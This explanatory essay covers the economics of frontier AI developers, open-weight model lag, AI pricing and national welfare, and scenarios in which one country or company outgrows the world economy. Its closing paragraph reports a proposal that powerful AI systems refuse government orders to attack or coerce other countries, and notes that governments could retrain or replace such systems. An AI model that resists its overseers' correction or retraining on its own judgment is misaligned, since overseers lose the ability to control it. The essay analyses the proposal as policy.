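OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers that rent most of their chips. OpenAI, founded in 2015, set off the current boom when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia were already among the world's largest companies when ChatGPT came out. By late 2026, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each.

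### The leading developers at the end of 2026

On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on an index that combines many tests, the highest of any publicly available model (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). In a different comparison, OpenAI's best model is level with Anthropic's (Parekh 2026, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*).

Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in revenue. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $81 billion. OpenAI's had been stuck at $50 billion for two months, according to the investor newsletter *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI* (Sharp, 2026). But Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners. Axios reported in October that OpenAI would have about $70 billion if it counted the same way, so Anthropic's lead is probably closer to 15% than 60%.

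| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, late 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion, or about $70 billion counted Anthropic's way |
| Value | $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, 19 November | $1.25 trillion, proposed to investors in October |
| Compute it has agreed to buy | $895 billion | $750 billion |
| Net loss in 2025 | $42 billion | $60.4 billion |

The valuations are unreliable. The Associated Press calculated Anthropic's from the closing share price on the company's first day of trading. The shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. OpenAI had lowered its proposed valuation by $150 billion, according to Ishtiaque's *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (2026).

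About $34 billion of Anthropic's 2025 loss was an accounting charge rather than cash spent, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The charge arose because Anthropic had raised money with notes that investors could exchange for shares at a fixed price. For example, a company might borrow $1 billion on notes that convert at $5 a share, which lets the lender claim 200 million shares. If the share price rises to $50, those shares are worth $10 billion, and the company records a $9 billion loss without paying out any cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the same explanation for the $80 billion loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026.

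Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. In the third quarter, its revenue was about $17 billion and it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, a ratio of 1.72. The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter, before Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and brought in $13.1 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

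OpenAI has therefore lost its lead in revenue to another newcomer, and it may also be losing ground to Google, an established company. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argues that the contest is now between Anthropic and Google. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a hugely popular product. Google can pay for its recovery with advertising profits and runs its models on its own chips.

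### Suppliers that are also shareholders

The established companies have profited from the newcomers' success. Amazon lent Anthropic billions of dollars in 2023 and 2024 on notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon now owns 14.7% of Anthropic and would own 23.8% if it converted its remaining notes. Google owns 13.7%. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing.

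Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that give them a claim on profits but almost no votes, so they can gain from its growth without controlling it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters and lets a separate trust elect a majority of the board.

Much of the newcomers' spending goes to established companies. Anthropic has promised Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion over ten years, and it pays SpaceX, which develops competing models, $1.25 billion a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, received nearly half of OpenAI's spending in 2025.

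The leading AI developers depend on other companies' machines, whereas Western Union owned its wires. Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers equal about eleven years of its current revenue, and OpenAI's equal fifteen. If their sales stopped growing, they would have trouble paying. Sharp warns that this could also hurt the suppliers, which are already counting on the money.

### Expensive to train and cheap to imitate

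A developer pays for training before it sells anything. Suppose it spends $2 billion on a model that gives 100 billion answers at a running cost of 1 cent each. Training adds 2 cents to the cost of each answer, so the developer has to charge 3 cents to break even. A rival that matches the model for $200 million can break even at 1.2 cents. If customers switch, the original developer has to cut its price and never recovers the $2 billion.

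Copying an AI advance is cheaper than making one because researchers publish many of their methods, engineers change employers, and a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Patents offer little protection because the law treats much AI research as too abstract to patent.

Running a popular model is still expensive. One informal estimate suggested that answering ChatGPT's users cost more each week than training GPT-4 had cost in total. An AI developer's costs therefore grow much faster with sales than those of an ordinary software company, which can serve one more customer at almost no cost.

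### Testing a prediction about established firms

In technology circles, a "moat" is whatever protects a company's profits from rivals. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, used Teece's theory to predict which AI companies would have one. They argued that secrecy and patents would not keep competitors out for long, but that scarce complementary assets would. They named six:

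- the computers and software for training
- the capacity to serve a finished model to millions of users
- safety testing and governance
- influence over the tests by which customers compare models
- large amounts of private data
- feedback from users, which improves the model and attracts more users.

They concluded that a few companies, most likely the established technology giants, would dominate general-purpose models. Newcomers would mainly build applications on top of those models, as app developers do on Apple's and Google's phones.

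The market is concentrated, as predicted, and the newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. The prediction about which companies would win was less accurate. Meta had far more users, data and money than Anthropic, but neither Parekh nor Pejic names it as one of the two leaders. Anthropic could rent the computers it lacked, and their owners had good reason to rent them out. Amazon earned more by supplying Anthropic than it could have by refusing and relying on its own models.

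Azoulay and colleagues allowed for this, writing that if the decisive assets were not yet visible, the industry would still be concentrated but new companies might control it. That makes their theory harder to refute. The theory fits the evidence best as a prediction about profit, because Anthropic and OpenAI have had to share profit with the owners of the assets they needed.

The paper's other possible source of competition was a "rogue" giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. Meta looked like one. In 2023 it offered its Llama model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the model's trained parameters, or weights, on a public forum. Meta then began to publish weights deliberately. By the end of 2023, start-ups and universities had built 30% of their new language models on Llama or its descendants.

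Chinese companies have since taken over that role. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight models from January 2025 to August 2026, nine made by Chinese developers and one by OpenAI. The last Meta model on the list dates from July 2024. A plausible reason is that Chinese developers don't have enough chips to serve customers around the world, and when they publish a model, other companies supply the chips.

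### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka measures the gap by counting the days from the public release of a model's weights back to the first day a closed model with at least the same score was available.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
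| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

Open-weight models fall a day further behind every day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best Chinese open-weight model was therefore about three months ahead of the best American one.

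The gap between open-weight and closed models used to be much wider. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four tests, setting the best result of the period to 100. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, while OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek's open-weight V3 scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Evidence of progress since then is less clear. Epoch AI once estimated an average lag of three months and now estimates four months for the period since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The one-month increase in Epoch AI's estimate may mean little, because a single release can move the average.

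The estimated lag of open models also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it more useful. The paper also finds the gap smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, a model that Raschka places further behind than most. Private tests probably better predict how a model will handle unfamiliar work, and their results suggest that the usual estimate of three or four months is too low.

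None of these measures includes unreleased models. Anthropic or OpenAI may have reached a given score months before releasing the model that achieved it.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

In the earlier example, a developer spent $2 billion on training. To recover that money, it has to earn $500 million a month above running costs if its model stays ahead for four months, or $1 billion a month if the lead lasts only two. A short lead can still be profitable, but only for a developer that has many customers ready to buy immediately and a better model coming soon.

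Customers pay for the newest closed models because each one can do some tasks that no earlier model could. Interconnects describes open models as always catching up. They make a task cheap soon after a closed model first makes it possible, but by then the closed developers are selling something more valuable. Mozilla finds that either kind of model can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. A company that wants AI to do a twelve-hour task has to pay for a closed model.

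Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited by Tech Policy Press. Closed models therefore earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of work. This comparison exaggerates the difference in what customers spend, because a company that runs an open model on its own computers pays for the machines instead of the model. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the low revenue figure does little to help its case.

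A lead may also help a developer stay ahead, because the developer can use its best model to help build the next one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that learning from user feedback will be the first technical area in which closed developers can pull clearly ahead. It also predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive business tasks, where a cheaper model that is good enough is preferred to a better one.

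### How a country can adopt AI and become poorer

Most countries have no leading AI developer and will pay foreign companies for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) study what happens when the supplier is powerful enough to set its price. In a simplified version of their model, an insurance company employs ten clerks at $30,000 each and could use AI to process the claims instead. The clerks would find other jobs, but because clerks all over the country would be looking at the same time, those jobs would pay only $20,000 each and produce output worth the same amount.

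| Yearly fee paid abroad | Insurer saves | Clerks lose | Country gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 | gains $150,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | breaks even |
| $270,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | loses $70,000 |

In every row the country gets more done, because AI processes the claims and the ten clerks produce $200,000 of other work. The insurer will pay any fee below the $300,000 its clerks cost, but the country gains only if the fee is below the $200,000 value of the clerks' new work. If the fee is between those two figures, the insurer profits by adopting AI and the country loses.

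The supplier can't always charge that much. Once every insurer has adopted AI and clerks' wages have fallen to $20,000, an insurer could drop the AI and rehire ten clerks for $200,000. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest fees at which companies still choose AI the *adoption frontier*, and show that a monopolist usually sets its fees there. At that fee, the clerks in this example would lose $100,000 and the insurer or its customers would gain $100,000, so the country would break even.

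The country does worse if going back is difficult. An insurer that closed its claims department years ago has lost the managers who knew how to run it and perhaps the software they used. The supplier can then raise the fee towards or beyond $270,000. Athey and Scott Morton warn that countries may lose skills and bargaining power this way.

The supplier can also charge in two ways, with a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. A fixed fee weighs most on small businesses. The paper compares a country's welfare with and without AI using the formula

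welfare with AI ÷ welfare without = (*m*₀ / *m*₁)^α × (*F* / (*F* + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (*Y*₁ / *Y*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are a business's running cost per unit before and after AI, α is the share of income that people spend on the industry, and σ, as in Krugman and Venables' model, is how readily they switch between its products. *F* is a licence fee that each business pays at home and that households receive, φ is the access fee it pays abroad, and *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are national income before and after AI.

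If α = 0.5, σ = 5, the access fee equals the licence fee and wages don't change, adopting AI doubles a business's fixed costs. Adoption is then profitable only if it cuts running costs by about 16%, and the supplier sets its usage fee to leave exactly that saving. Cheaper production multiplies welfare by 1.09. But higher fixed costs leave people with fewer than half as many businesses to choose from, which multiplies welfare by 0.92 and cancels the gain. Households also lose the licence fees of the businesses that closed, which cuts their income by 5% and leaves the country 5% worse off, even though wages haven't fallen.

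That result depends on how much people value choice. The paper's model also treats the licence fees as income that the country would otherwise have kept, and a country whose businesses made little profit would have less to lose. The model shows how the harm could happen but doesn't estimate how large it would be.

A rise in the price of AI can hurt displaced workers a second time. With most labour-saving machines, a higher price leads some employers to hire people again. But Athey and Scott Morton assume that a business either adopts AI or doesn't, so a price rise from $50,000 to $150,000 would not lead it to rehire any clerks. The clerks would still earn less and would also pay more for insurance.

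### When competition protects the buyer

Suppose two suppliers can each process the claims at a cost of $40,000. If the insurer can switch between them easily, each has a reason to undercut the other until the fee is close to $40,000, and the country gains about $160,000 a year. Competition lowers both the access fee and the usage fee. A government that caps only the usage fee may achieve much less, because the supplier can raise the access fee instead.

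Several companies sell leading models, but local firms in a small country may have only one realistic choice if the other companies don't adapt their products to its language or laws. A monopoly elsewhere in the supply chain, such as in chips, can also keep the price of AI high however many developers compete. Competition between AI suppliers also does nothing to provide the decent work that clerks still need.

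The developers' accounts don't currently suggest that they are overcharging. OpenAI has been spending far more than it earns, so its investors have been subsidizing its customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic have together agreed to buy more than $1.6 trillion of compute, and they will need much higher revenue to pay for it. They could get that by selling more AI at the same price, or by charging more once customers find it hard to leave.

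Open-weight models limit how much AI developers can charge. Interconnects expects open models to gain ground in repetitive work such as processing insurance claims, and if one of them can do that work for $50,000, nobody can charge $270,000 for long. This protects customers most in routine office work, where AI is also most likely to replace people, and less in the newest and most valuable tasks, which only closed models can do.

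This protection depends on companies continuing to release open models, and they could stop. Meta lost its place as a leading publisher of open models within two years, and Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open weights in 2026 before deciding against it. If releases stopped, a country could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind newer ones every month.

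## Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In every case so far, the new technology left plenty of work that only people could do, and the leading countries still needed other countries' workers. Container shipping led factories to move to East Asia largely because wages there were lower. Some economists and AI researchers expect AI and robots to eventually do most work, and past cases may be a poor guide if that happens.

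### When machines do most of the work

Low wages would lose most of their power to attract manufacturers. Suppose a shirt takes half an hour to sew, wages are $1 an hour in Bangladesh and $20 in Ohio, and shipping it to Ohio costs 50 cents. Sewing the shirt in Bangladesh saves $9. If a robot can sew it for 30 cents in either place, sewing it in Ohio saves the 50 cents of shipping.

Income from automated production would go mainly to its owners, who may live in another country. A foreign-owned factory might add $10 million a year to the value of its materials and pay $6 million of that in wages, so the host country keeps at least the $6 million. If robots replace the workers, the host keeps only taxes and rent, although the whole $10 million still counts towards its output. A country could therefore produce a large share of the world's output but receive a small share of its income. *The Political-Economic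 Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an essay by an Oxford economist, describes an extreme outcome in which production and military power no longer depend on population size, and an "AI black hole" centred on the United States and China absorbs much of the world economy.

AI might also speed up its own improvement. Suppose AI does the research and doubles the efficiency of AI models in a year, so that the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have gone, the next one arrives in nine months and the one after that in less than seven. If each takes three times as much, the next one arrives in 18 months, and progress slows. Experiments also need computing power, which doesn't double just because the models have improved. If progress does speed up, a head start becomes more valuable. A six-month lead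 is worth half a doubling when doublings take a year, and two doublings when they take three months.

### How fast the leader would have to grow

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He calls his answer speculative.

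The United States produces about 25% of world output, or one-third as much as everyone else combined. At 90% it would produce nine times as much as everyone else, so its output relative to the rest would have to grow 27-fold. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of 27, about 3.3, divided by the difference between the two growth rates:

| Share of world output | Growth relative to the rest | Years if the leader grows 2 points a year faster | 10 points faster | 30 points faster |
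|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3-fold | 55 | 11 | 4 |
| 90% | 27-fold | 165 | 33 | 11 |
| 99% | 297-fold | 285 | 57 | 19 |

No leading economy has ever grown 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world for decades. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1980, roughly seven points faster than the world as a whole, but it started far behind and could adopt what others had invented.

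Davidson says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison is generous because, by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share rose eightfold only if one counts from about 1500. It rose from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870, and a similar threefold rise would take the United States to about half of world output.

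### The argument for a runaway lead

If two countries both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson argues that this would change once AI could do both mental and physical work. Output could then pay for more machines, which would do more work and produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. His illustration uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

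where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. Suppose country A starts with an output of 30 and country B with 10, and *k* is 0.001. A grows by 3% a year at first and B by 1%. After 20 years A produces 75 and B 12.5, so A's lead has doubled from three times to six. After 30 years A produces 300 and B about 14, a lead of 21 times. The equation makes A's output infinite after 33 years, which is impossible, so it can describe only the period before some physical limit applies. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

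Trade weakens the argument that one country could outgrow the rest, because trading partners grow together. If the United States has 25% of world output and stops trading with other countries, they can trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than 50% of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have more than that.

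A leader that stopped trading would also have to replace foreign suppliers such as ASML, which makes chip-making machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. If the leader's economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months, so a government that wanted dominance might accept the loss. It could also avoid any fall in output by withdrawing from trade gradually.

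### Whether other countries could copy the leader

Davidson thinks the best objection to his argument is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that other countries had developed. AI models are cheap to imitate, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. A rival could also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

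The effect of a few months' delay depends on how fast the economy is growing. Suppose a follower reaches every stage four months after the leader. If output doubles every year, the follower's output stays about 21% below what it would have been without the delay, which is a modest gap. If output doubles every month, the same delay leaves the follower with one-sixteenth of the output it would otherwise have had. Copying is therefore an effective response at any growth rate yet seen, but a weak one in the extreme case Davidson has in mind.

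A reader commenting online on Davidson's article, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that copying would also become harder. Once AI systems did the research, no employee would know the secrets, so rivals would have nobody to hire or bribe. The reader concludes that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. But this argument addresses only theft from the laboratory, and customers could still study the products.

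The leader's own companies would want to sell those products. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots with the machines that German factories already have. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the new robots would be too, and each generation would build the next one there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make the country richer, and risk losing the customers to Chinese developers. Davidson thinks such a ban would require either a small group that had seized power or an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian countries, perhaps by extending today's controls on chip exports.

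If American companies bought the German factories, production would stay in Germany but much of the income would go to the United States. A country can protect itself by owning shares abroad, as Norway does through its oil fund, but only if it has money to invest before its workers lose their bargaining power.

In a later article, Forethought treats the United States producing 99% of world output as the default outcome if American companies developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The article gives no new calculation for the figure, and the more cautious conclusion of 2025 is better supported.

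Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a temporary monopoly on the best AI, perhaps from being first to automate AI research, and would then have to turn that lead into physical equipment. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company with $1 trillion and a nine-month lead over rivals would have to double its capital every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double once a year just after AI matches human abilities, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion. He calls the outcome unlikely, though he later raised his estimate of its chances, assuming AI would by then have improved well beyond human level.

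### Why better robots could widen the gap between rich and poor countries

Economists at the IMF have modelled a less extreme change. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, compare two regions that produce the same goods with labour, ordinary capital and "robots", a term that includes AI software. The regions differ only in overall productivity, which makes output per person 15 times higher in the rich one, about the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Firms choose how many robots to use according to what workers cost:

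robots per worker in the rich region ÷ robots per worker in the poor region = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

In the model, σ measures how easily robots replace workers, and wages are about 14 times higher in the rich region than in the poor one. If σ = 1, the rich region has 14 times as many robots per worker as the poor region. If σ = 3, it has more than 2,700 times as many. Robots' share of income is then 4% in the rich region and about 0.02% in the poor one.

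Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots everywhere. With σ = 1, both regions gain equally. With σ = 3, output in the rich region rises by about 39% in the long run, while the poor region gains much less because it has so few robots to improve. Even if the poor region gained nothing, the ratio between them would rise only from 15 to about 21. That is a serious setback for poor countries, but it is a one-time increase, very different from Davidson's runaway lead.

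The transition could be worse for the poor region than the long-run outcome. Investment in robots earns high returns in the rich region, so savers in the poor region send their money there, and the poor region's output and wages fall for years. Those savers eventually collect income from the robots they financed abroad. If the poor region blocks the outflow, it avoids most of the decline but loses that income.

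The size of the effect depends on σ, which is uncertain from the available data. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1% higher wage was associated with about 1.65% more industrial robots per factory worker, and the study treats 1.5 to 3 as a plausible range. Middle-income countries raised their share of the world's industrial robots from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, mostly because of China, so a country can evidently install robots well before its wages reach American levels.

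When robots replace only unskilled workers, the rich region's gain falls from 39% to 23%, because skilled workers are still in short supply. But poor countries may then suffer permanently, because they specialize in goods that take a lot of unskilled labour. Robots make those goods cheaper, so poor countries' exports buy fewer imports. In one version of the model, the poor region's output ends up lower than before.

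Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, study the same danger with a simpler formula, world output = *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α. With two units of capital for each unit of labour, an increase in α from 0.35 to 0.45 raises world output by 7%, but labour's share falls from 65% to 55%, so labour income falls by 9%. A country that owns no capital and earns its income by selling labour-intensive goods loses the same 9%.

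Those losses may not last. Higher returns encourage people to build more capital, and when labour and capital are the only inputs, wages eventually rise above their earlier level. Korinek and Stiglitz also expect countries such as China, which have already moved beyond cheap labour, to be among the winners. Their main worry is that a government can tax the winners from automation to help the losers at home, but no institution can do that between countries. They propose global rules on competition and on taxing digital companies, and suggest that poor countries direct AI towards farming and services.

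Newer IMF studies of AI also find that countries diverge, but they disagree about how long the divergence lasts. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) describes it as temporary but potentially long-lasting, because the better-prepared advanced economies adopt AI first. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) predicts that differences in growth will persist even if poor countries improve their skills and their access to data and technology. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) recommends making AI cheaper to learn and use in countries with weak schooling, rather than only widening access.

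### Bottlenecks, minerals and land

Work that AI can't do could hold the leader back. Suppose AI and robots do nine-tenths of all work at no cost, and everyone moves into the last tenth, where workers are no more productive than before. Output can then rise at most tenfold. If only the United States had this technology, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 77%, well short of 90%. Mines, power stations and chip factories also take years to build, at least until robots can build them faster.

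Minerals and land might replace labour as the scarce inputs. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if machines could replace workers completely, the cost of a machine would set a ceiling on wages, and in the long run all the gains from higher productivity would go to the owners of natural resources. An AI leader that wanted to build billions of robots would have to buy copper from countries such as Chile, so part of its growth would raise incomes there. Countries with such resources might do much better than those that have only workers to offer.

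Technology can also reduce the need for a resource. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of oil exporters, which would lose income if AI cut demand for fuel and might then be unable to pay for imported food. Owning a mineral is a secure advantage only if the new machines need it and engineers can't find a substitute.

Davidson considers space as a source of new resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could become far larger than any economy on Earth. However, a country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of those resources, which would leave its share unchanged. Space is therefore more likely to make an existing lead permanent than to create one. The space scenario is also far more speculative than the rest of his argument, since nobody knows when such an industry would be possible.

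### Where companies and factories would go

Companies might also spread production out, or move it, for their own reasons. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* notes that companies already choose their legal home fairly freely. Tesla and SpaceX, for example, moved theirs to Texas from Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes. Staff are harder to move, but if AI agents did much of the work, a company could switch them from one country's data centres to another's. The article predicts that companies will choose places with plenty of computing power, light regulation and cheap electricity, and warns that Europe will lose out.

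Electricity probably matters less than this suggests, because Lokshin found that hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost of computing. The other two conditions favour the United States for now. But companies that can move easily can also leave the leading country, and governments competing to attract them may cut taxes. Lower taxes would make it harder for any country to support people whose work AI had replaced.

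Robots might also disperse factories. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, argue that garment factories are in Bangladesh because sewing soft cloth has needed human hands. If robots could do it, factories would move closer to customers. Factories could also be smaller if robots made retooling cheaper, because today a factory has to make many copies of a product to pay for it. If setup costs $20,000, retooling costs $80,000 and each shirt earns $5 above its running cost, the factory must make 20,000 shirts to break even. If retooling cost $5,000, it would need to make only 5,000.

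Such a factory would need very reliable robots. On a line with 50 stations that each work correctly 99% of the time, only about 60% of runs finish without a failure, and people have to stand by to fix the rest. If each station works correctly 99.99% of the time, 99.5% of runs finish without a failure, and someone could supervise from far away. Fang and colleagues expect some factories with no workers on site to be built in dry, sunny places with steady temperatures, which suit machines.

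The theory depends on robots that do not exist yet. By the paper's rough figures, robots can do only 30 to 50% of the electronics assembly tasks that involve flexible parts, and they would need to do somewhere above 90% before a factory could operate without workers. Factories would also still buy parts from one another, which kept industry clustered in Krugman and Venables' model. Even if the theory is right, industry could concentrate in rich countries, because the customers with the most money live there. Moving shirt production from Bangladesh to many small towns in Ohio, for example, would spread industry out within the United States but make it more concentrated internationally.

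### How other governments could respond

Other countries would respond if the leader pulled ahead, and the American government has already given them reason to fear losing access to American models. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions.

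*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses two questions to plan for such events: how fast the best AI improves, and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. The answers produce four possible worlds, which the paper calls Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

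Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap, and is closest to Davidson's scenario. Developers learn to stop others from copying their models, American systems pull away from Chinese ones, and Washington restricts the most powerful models for security reasons. A middle power's best protection is then control of something the United States needs, such as ASML's machines or South Korea's memory chips. If the gap is small, a country can use an open model whatever Washington decides, and its success depends on how quickly its firms and public services change. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think that adapting AI to their own economies is the contest middle powers can win. A country can pursue both policies, and Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider control of a bottleneck valuable in almost every future.

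Forethought recommends using that control aggressively. Allied countries would demand the same access to AI as American companies get, and threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refused. They would also buy shares in AI developers and host secure data centres for them. The threat would work only if the allies could accept China as a supplier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Siding wholly with one superpower is quicker and cheaper, but Chatham House warns that it leaves junior partners with few options if the superpower's priorities change.

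An ally's bargaining power would probably shrink as the leader advanced. An embargo on chip-making machines would hurt the United States badly today, but much less once American AI and robots could build them. Forethought therefore suggests, as a second safeguard, pressing early for the most powerful AI systems to refuse any order to attack or coerce other countries. With it, the leader could still outgrow everyone, but people elsewhere could be rich and independent with a tiny share of world output. However, a leader could retrain or replace an AI system that refused its orders unless it had permanently given up the power to do so, which few governments would agree to.
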